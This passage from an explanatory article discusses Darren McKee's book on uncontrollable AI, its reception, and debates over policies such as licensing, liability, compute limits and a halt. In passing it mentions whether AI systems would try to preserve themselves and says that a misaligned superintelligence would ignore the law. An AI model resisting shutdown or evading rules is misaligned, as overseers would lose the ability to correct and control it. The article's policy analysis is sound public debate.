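McKee has also been a guest on John Sherman's podcast, The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. Sherman, a former journalist, wants to reach much the same audience as McKee, and the episode notes in The AI Risk Network's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity* include the line "no tech background required". But his pitch is far starker. According to its description, the show is solely about human extinction, which may be as little as two to ten years away, and will name the heroes and villains. By April 2026, Sherman put his own p(doom) at 75–80% within two to five years.

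McKee's longer interviews have a different tone. He spent much of his interview with Greenberg on imagination and uncertainty, and regretted that the media need a snippet of someone giving a 10%, 90% or 0% chance of extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023), which runs at least an hour and a half, covers how fast AI systems think, whether they would try to preserve themselves, and which safety measures to adopt. While still writing the book, McKee told an Effective Altruism Forum poster that it probably wouldn't be "as alarmist" as their post.

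Unlike Sherman, McKee wants to talk about more than extinction. He finds it unfortunate that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about biased algorithms or privacy have tended to form rival camps. Better tools for understanding why an AI system makes a decision would help with both problems. He suggested that each camp list 5 to 15 policies it wants and that they work together on any that overlap. He pointed out that he worries about extinction and still buys anti-malarial bed nets.

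Some of Sherman's guests have also come to doubt that extinction is the best topic to start with. The journalist Jacob Ward argued in December 2025 that focusing on extinction alone alienates the public. The following March, on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, Sherman and Max Winga of the campaign group ControlAI debated whether to talk about extinction directly or begin with the harms people already see. Later that month Sherman interviewed Philip Trippenbach, strategy director of the Seismic Foundation, which runs publicity campaigns about AI risk. Trippenbach had found that AI's effects on jobs and children, and its links to suicide, were overtaking extinction in Google searches. He thinks a complaint about unfairness may move people more than a warning that everyone will die.

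Searches show what people already worry about, which may be a poor guide to what would change their minds. Sherman himself complains that 80% of the public agree with the movement but almost nobody turns up. If he is right, clearer explanations of the danger, which McKee is good at, might not be what the movement most needs.

Sherman did record one newcomer's reaction in May 2026, when he put the case that AI could cause human extinction to Elena Schlossberg, who had spent twelve years fighting data centres in Virginia and hadn't heard it laid out that way before. She didn't believe that AI would become self-aware, but she thought it might trigger a catastrophe by mistake, and mentioned the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. McKee's explanation of the danger might have avoided her objection, since he tells readers early on that an AI doesn't have to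 be conscious to cause harm.

None of this is experimental evidence. Researchers could gather some by giving randomly chosen newcomers a chapter from one book or the other, or a warning about extinction or about jobs, and asking about their beliefs before, immediately after and a month later. When a test came up in the comments on his review, McKee said it would be nice but impossible. He seems to have meant a test of whether longer books lose readers, which would be difficult, but testing which chapter persuades people would be much easier.

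### Reviews and reach

Tegmark's front-cover endorsement, quoted by London Futurists, calls the book "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date". The philosopher William MacAskill called it the "most accessible and engaging introduction" to AI risk that he had read. These are impressive endorsers for a first-time author who appears to have self-published the book. But authors print only favourable endorsements, and both men were already worried about AI.

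McCluskey's review is more informative because he also lists what he disliked. He calls *Uncontrollable* "by far the best introduction" for people who know little about AI, and suitable for a wider range of readers than most books for laypeople. Fourteen months after publication, he found nothing in it that events had clearly discredited, which is unusual for a book about AI. He estimates that its faults, mostly overconfidence, make it perhaps 10% less valuable than an ideal book, though he says no such book exists and he isn't wise enough to write one. He and MacAskill both praised the book before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so neither was comparing the two.

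The Charlatan's student reviewer is probably closest to the reader McKee had in mind. The reviewer found the book a quick read even for people unfamiliar with AI, liked the silly pictures that image generators had produced by misunderstanding a task, and called the developments it describes "genuinely terrifying". The reviewer ends by asking how high the chance of extinction has to be before people start asking questions. McKee is careful about jargon, but the reviewer couldn't tell whether his phrase "our final invention" meant humanity's greatest invention or the one that destroys it. The phrase usually means that machines would do the inventing from then on.

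The book hasn't reached as many people as McKee wanted. In his comments on LessWrong, he blames his lack of name recognition, institutional support and a large existing following. He adds that people who do read it seem to really like it, but this is weak evidence, because people bored by a book seldom finish it and write to the author. His explanation for the small audience is more convincing. He estimated that the AI safety community could largely account for 6,000 to 8,000 sales of the rival book by paying for reading groups and the like, and *Uncontrollable* had no comparable support.

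McKee had his own podcast, which had been running since 2008 and had over 4.5 million downloads by the end of 2023. The bonus episode containing the book's introduction came two years later, and Roach (2025), in *The Introduction to Darren McKee's Uncontrollable*, lists it as number 723. The downloads therefore built up over roughly 700 episodes, an average of between 6,000 and 7,000 each.

McKee has therefore done much of his public explaining on other people's podcasts. In *Darren McKee on explaining AI risk to the public*, he and Hastings-Woodhouse discussed common objections and how a non-expert can follow the online debate. In January 2026 he discussed the book on SGEM, a podcast that emergency doctors listen to. After questions about nuclear power and Asimov's laws, the host asked him for three questions that doctors could ask before letting an AI tool help with triage, notes or scans.

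## What McKee asks governments and citizens to do

McKee wants governments to treat safe AI much as the United States once treated landing on the Moon. His main proposal is a publicly funded effort to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade", along with rules for the companies that build the most powerful systems. He wants the benefits of AI and thinks people will support a goal more readily than a ban.

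### The programme

Much of the public money would go to research on alignment and related problems. McKee says that people developing AI outnumber those working on its safety by 100 to 1. The rules deal with more specific dangers:

- Audits and evaluations would have people test powerful models for dangerous abilities, so that a company doesn't release one because it failed to look.
- Licensing would keep companies from building the most powerful systems until they had met certain conditions, and would give governments something to take away afterwards.
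- Transparency rules would let governments know what companies are building and what precautions they take.
- Liability would make companies pay for the harm their models do, so that they can't keep the profits and leave the costs to everyone else.
- Better security, both digital and physical, would make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a model.
- Labels on AI content would make it harder to pass off fake pictures and recordings as real.
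- Compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips that train and run it, would make it harder to build a powerful system in secret. Governments would track where advanced chips go, who has them and how they use them.

McKee would apply some transparency rules to every AI company but cares most about holding the multi-billion-dollar ones to account. He would also like countries to agree on how to regulate AI chips, since a national register would not cover activity abroad.

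Liability is probably the weakest of these against the danger he cares about most. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would have far too little reason to be careful. Liability is likely to do more to prevent ordinary accidents than catastrophes, which call for rules that apply before the harm, such as licensing.

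### Too mild for a moonshot?

McCluskey thinks the rules fall well short of the goal. He says they sound as if they came from the Department of Homeland Security or today's NASA rather than the NASA of the 1960s, and that they would make people think perhaps 10% more carefully but mostly carry on as before. He is least impressed by labelling, because although it would help detect a lot of amateur deepfakes, a professional disinformation agency or a misaligned superintelligence would probably ignore the law.

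McKee considers stronger liability one of the safer ideas, though he warns that if it slowed American companies significantly, the most powerful AI might come from countries with weaker legal systems. He points out that slowing down unsafe AI is a different goal from creating safe AI. Most of his rules serve the first goal, and only the research funding clearly serves the second.

McCluskey also objects that McKee has no plan for deciding which experts to trust, a problem that more money wouldn't fix. The Apollo programme employed rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise. Many people believe they are experts at making AI safe, but they are far from agreeing on which methods are most promising. McCluskey suspects that researchers have already found a few strategies that would work but haven't argued for them well enough to persuade most of their colleagues. A government official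 handing out grants would presumably find it even harder to identify those strategies.

This is a serious gap, but it isn't a reason to reject the programme. A funder that can't identify the right approach can still pay for several, and for better ways of testing them, as funders of medical research do. The deadline is harder to defend. In 1961 everyone knew what a successful Moon landing would look like, but researchers have no agreed test of whether a superintelligence is safe. A government could therefore declare success by 2030 without having achieved it.

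McCluskey doesn't blame McKee for much of this. He wishes he could call the section on solutions a serious flaw in the book, but he finds it a more accurate picture of the leading safety plans than he would like.

### Asking companies to predict what they will build

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg told McKee he didn't really expect rules on transparency and testing to prevent AGI, or even to reveal that a company was about to build it, since the tests could miss a sudden jump in ability.

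McKee says companies should have to pass safety checks before they train a model as well as before they release it. They should also write down in advance what they expect the model to be able to do. He compares this to pre-registration in science, where researchers record what they expect to find before they run a trial so they can't quietly change their predictions afterwards.

Suppose a company says that its next model will use five times as much computing power as the last one and will therefore be able to do seven particular things. After the company trains the model, testers check whether it can do them. If the company was mostly right, McKee would trust it somewhat more. If it was completely wrong, it evidently doesn't know how powerful its models will be, and he would give it less leeway to make them.

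The proposal has an advantage over ordinary safety tests, because even a harmless ability counts as a warning if it is unexpected. If a model's developers failed to predict that it would speak fluent Welsh, they might also have missed a dangerous ability.

A regulator would need to stop companies from making vague forecasts such as "better at coding". One standard method is to ask for the probability that each ability will appear, then square the gap between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better. A company that forecasts a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the ability appears and 0.81 if it doesn't. A company that always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so it gains nothing by hedging. The regulator should probably treat models that are weaker than forecast differently from those that are stronger, since a weaker model mainly hurts shareholders.

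No scoring method covers an ability that nobody thought to list, which was Greenberg's worry. A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every new generation of models had a 5% chance of a dangerous surprise, a company would have a 63% chance of getting through nine generations without one. Regulators might then trust the company a lot, even though its tenth model would be as risky as its first.

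McKee's proposal would therefore expose companies that regularly misjudge their models, but it might not warn of the one jump that mattered. He didn't claim it would, and said such jumps were a reason to have more people evaluating AI and studying how it works.

McKee points to problems on which countries have cooperated, though imperfectly, as evidence that governments could manage such measures. Many have agreed to ban landmines, and countries have largely repaired the hole in the ozone layer and kept nuclear weapons from spreading very far. He hopes for a similar "mixed success" with AI, and thinks the attempt would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of working. The nuclear example is less reassuring than he suggests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and if a single uncontrollable superintelligence is enough for disaster, a similarly partial success with AI would not prevent it.

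### Limits based on capability

In November 2026, AI companies began to discuss a related idea. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

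A model with a perplexity of 2 is roughly as unsure about the next word fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

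Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. McKee's proposal needs such forecasts. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, so a forecast based on loss alone would have rated them about equally capable, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

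Kaplan fears that if companies limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. He also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results.

McKee would restrict companies that don't understand their models, while Pachocki would restrict any model above a certain strength until the company could monitor it properly. Pachocki's plan seems safer against a sudden jump in ability, because companies would have to stop and check before going further. But somebody still has to set the limits, and they can't tell from a loss of 0.76 alone that a model can now solve open problems in mathematics.

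McKee's audits and licences could help with a weakness in the companies' plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed limits in a November 30 essay, but The Rupture Brief reports that they named no outside verifier or government overseer. Kaplan raises the idea of placing evaluators inside the companies. Without some outside check, each company would set its own limit, measure its own model and decide whether it was allowed to continue.

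This debate also matters for compute governance. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing power seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. A register of chips would show who could build a powerful system today, but the number of chips needed to build one keeps falling.

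### Safe innovation or a halt

That is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares want such a low limit on chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, unless an international authority monitors them. They would also ban publishing further AI research, and countries would enforce the halt by bombing data centres if nothing else worked.

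The limit of eight GPUs seemed laughable to McKee, though he tried to keep an open mind. Companies were already training their best models on tens of thousands of GPUs and planning data centres with 100,000, or 12,500 times the limit. He wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to explain how companies, billionaires and governments would react, and how the plan could be legal or politically possible. For example, if the plan wrecked the economy, voters might replace any politician who supported it. He was baffled that a book with such extreme proposals spent so little space on them.

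Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the danger differently. They hold that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. On that view, a licensing system that stops nine projects and approves the tenth has failed. They set the limit on chips so low because nobody knows how many it would take to build something dangerous, and they want to ban publication because a better method could reduce the number. They accept that a halt would be neither easy nor cheap, but they don't think anything less would work. They don't expect one country to do it alone, and Soares argued on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast *The World Unpacked* that the United States, China and other countries should stop superintelligence together.

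People on their side of the argument don't necessarily dislike the technology either. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also spoke to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking. He said that a superintelligence people could steer and control might bring abundance and flourishing, which is close to McKee's own hope. They disagree about whether anyone can learn to control one while companies keep building more powerful systems.

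McKee is right that a proposal this drastic needs a detailed plan. Outside the book, advocates of a halt have worked out more of the details. One proposed agreement would take effect in stages, and it comes with methods for locating existing AI chips and a list of immediate steps. Another would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict AI internationally, which its supporters call an "off switch", and use them for a halt later. These plans address some of McKee's questions about procedure, but governments might not agree to them.

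The two sides also disagree about how widely to seek allies. McKee would propose five or ten more palatable measures, find supporters wherever he could and make progress in smaller steps. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that adding issues such as deepfakes would distract from the main danger and could put off people who dislike regulation.

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a halt has a 2% chance of being adopted and would remove 90% of the risk, while McKee's package has a 40% chance and would remove 10%. The expected reductions are:

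Halt: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

McKee's package: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

McKee's package has the larger expected reduction in risk here. If it would remove only 2% of the risk, however, its expected reduction falls to 0.008, which is less than the halt's. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the share it removes near zero. McKee thinks his package is more likely to succeed than theirs, although he concedes that both may be unlikely.

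The calculation also assumes that people must choose, but they may not have to. Any halt would require governments to know where the chips are, which McKee wants them to find out anyway. In a comment on LessWrong, McKee said that strong enough requirements for safe innovation might slow or restrict development. In *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, a supporter who wanted a global moratorium regretted that the book does not call for a shutdown, but thought that rules on liability, recalls and evaluations could produce one in practice. A strict licensing system would never approve a superintelligence that nobody could show was safe.

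A ban has also become less outlandish since McKee reviewed the rival book in 2025. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until guidelines were in place and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The same month, according to Altman and Brockman, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models at "a real competitive cost". McKee can no longer treat a halt as something only two authors would propose, but his doubts about feasibility still stand, since the bill may never become law and one company's temporary pause falls far short of a treaty.

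### What citizens can do

McKee admits that one person can't easily change much. He suggests that readers either persuade people with more power or do some of the work themselves. He thinks they will probably achieve the most by asking their political representatives for policies such as compute governance, liability and audits. They can also tell friends what they have learned, volunteer, look for work in AI safety, or donate to organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, which The Charlatan gives as an example.

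The book refers readers to the website 80,000 Hours for career advice. McCluskey says the site looked respectable when the book came out but that its reliability has since become controversial, and he links to a post urging it to take OpenAI off its job board. McKee's readers therefore have to decide whom to trust, which is a smaller version of the problem McCluskey raised about governments.

McKee doesn't want people to feel hopeless, but his reasons for hope are modest. He says nobody knows how things will turn out, and people are more likely to find solutions if they look for them. The supporter who gave away copies of the book found this a bit disappointing, but blamed the situation more than McKee. These are decent reasons to take small steps like writing a letter or making a donation, but they don't show how much those steps will help.

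### McKee and Canada

McKee followed some of this advice himself by joining the new board of advisors of AIGS Canada, which announced his appointment on October 12, 2023. The other members were Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Mario Gibney, one of the organisation's founders. The announcement calls the three newcomers leading experts on AI, which is generous to McKee, since his entry mentions only his policy work and his podcast.

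AIGS Canada describes itself in *Who we are* as a nonpartisan non-profit funded by individual Canadian donors. The board's job was to give feedback on policy, offer strategic advice and make the organisation more visible. Six days after announcing the board, AIGS published a white paper that it credited to experts and members across the country. McKee may have contributed, but his seat on the board doesn't make the paper's recommendations his. He was still on the board that December, and his Foresight Institute profile now describes the role in the past tense.

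McKee also presented his case to Canadian audiences. He gave a talk at Carleton University in Ottawa and discussed the book with Balkan Devlen on the podcast of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank in the same city.

Canada still has no general law on AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. It lapsed in January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session before the bill had passed. Parliament held hearings on AI in 2026, and the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* examines the technology's risks and opportunities.

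By June 2026 the Canadian government had a new national AI strategy, which Evan Solomon, the country's first AI minister, discussed in the Public Policy Forum's *Evan Solomon on the promise and perils of AI* (2026). The podcast episode *Canada's AI minister to Big Tech* notes that the strategy promises a Canadian supercomputer by 2031 and 60% adoption of AI by 2034, but offers little on how to govern the technology. The government has also proposed two bills, one on social media and AI chatbots and the other on privacy, which together would create a single digital regulator. Some legislators now want to ban superintelligence, but neither bill would do so. The bills deal mainly with harms that Canadians already face, so McKee's Canadian readers still have reason to write to their representatives.
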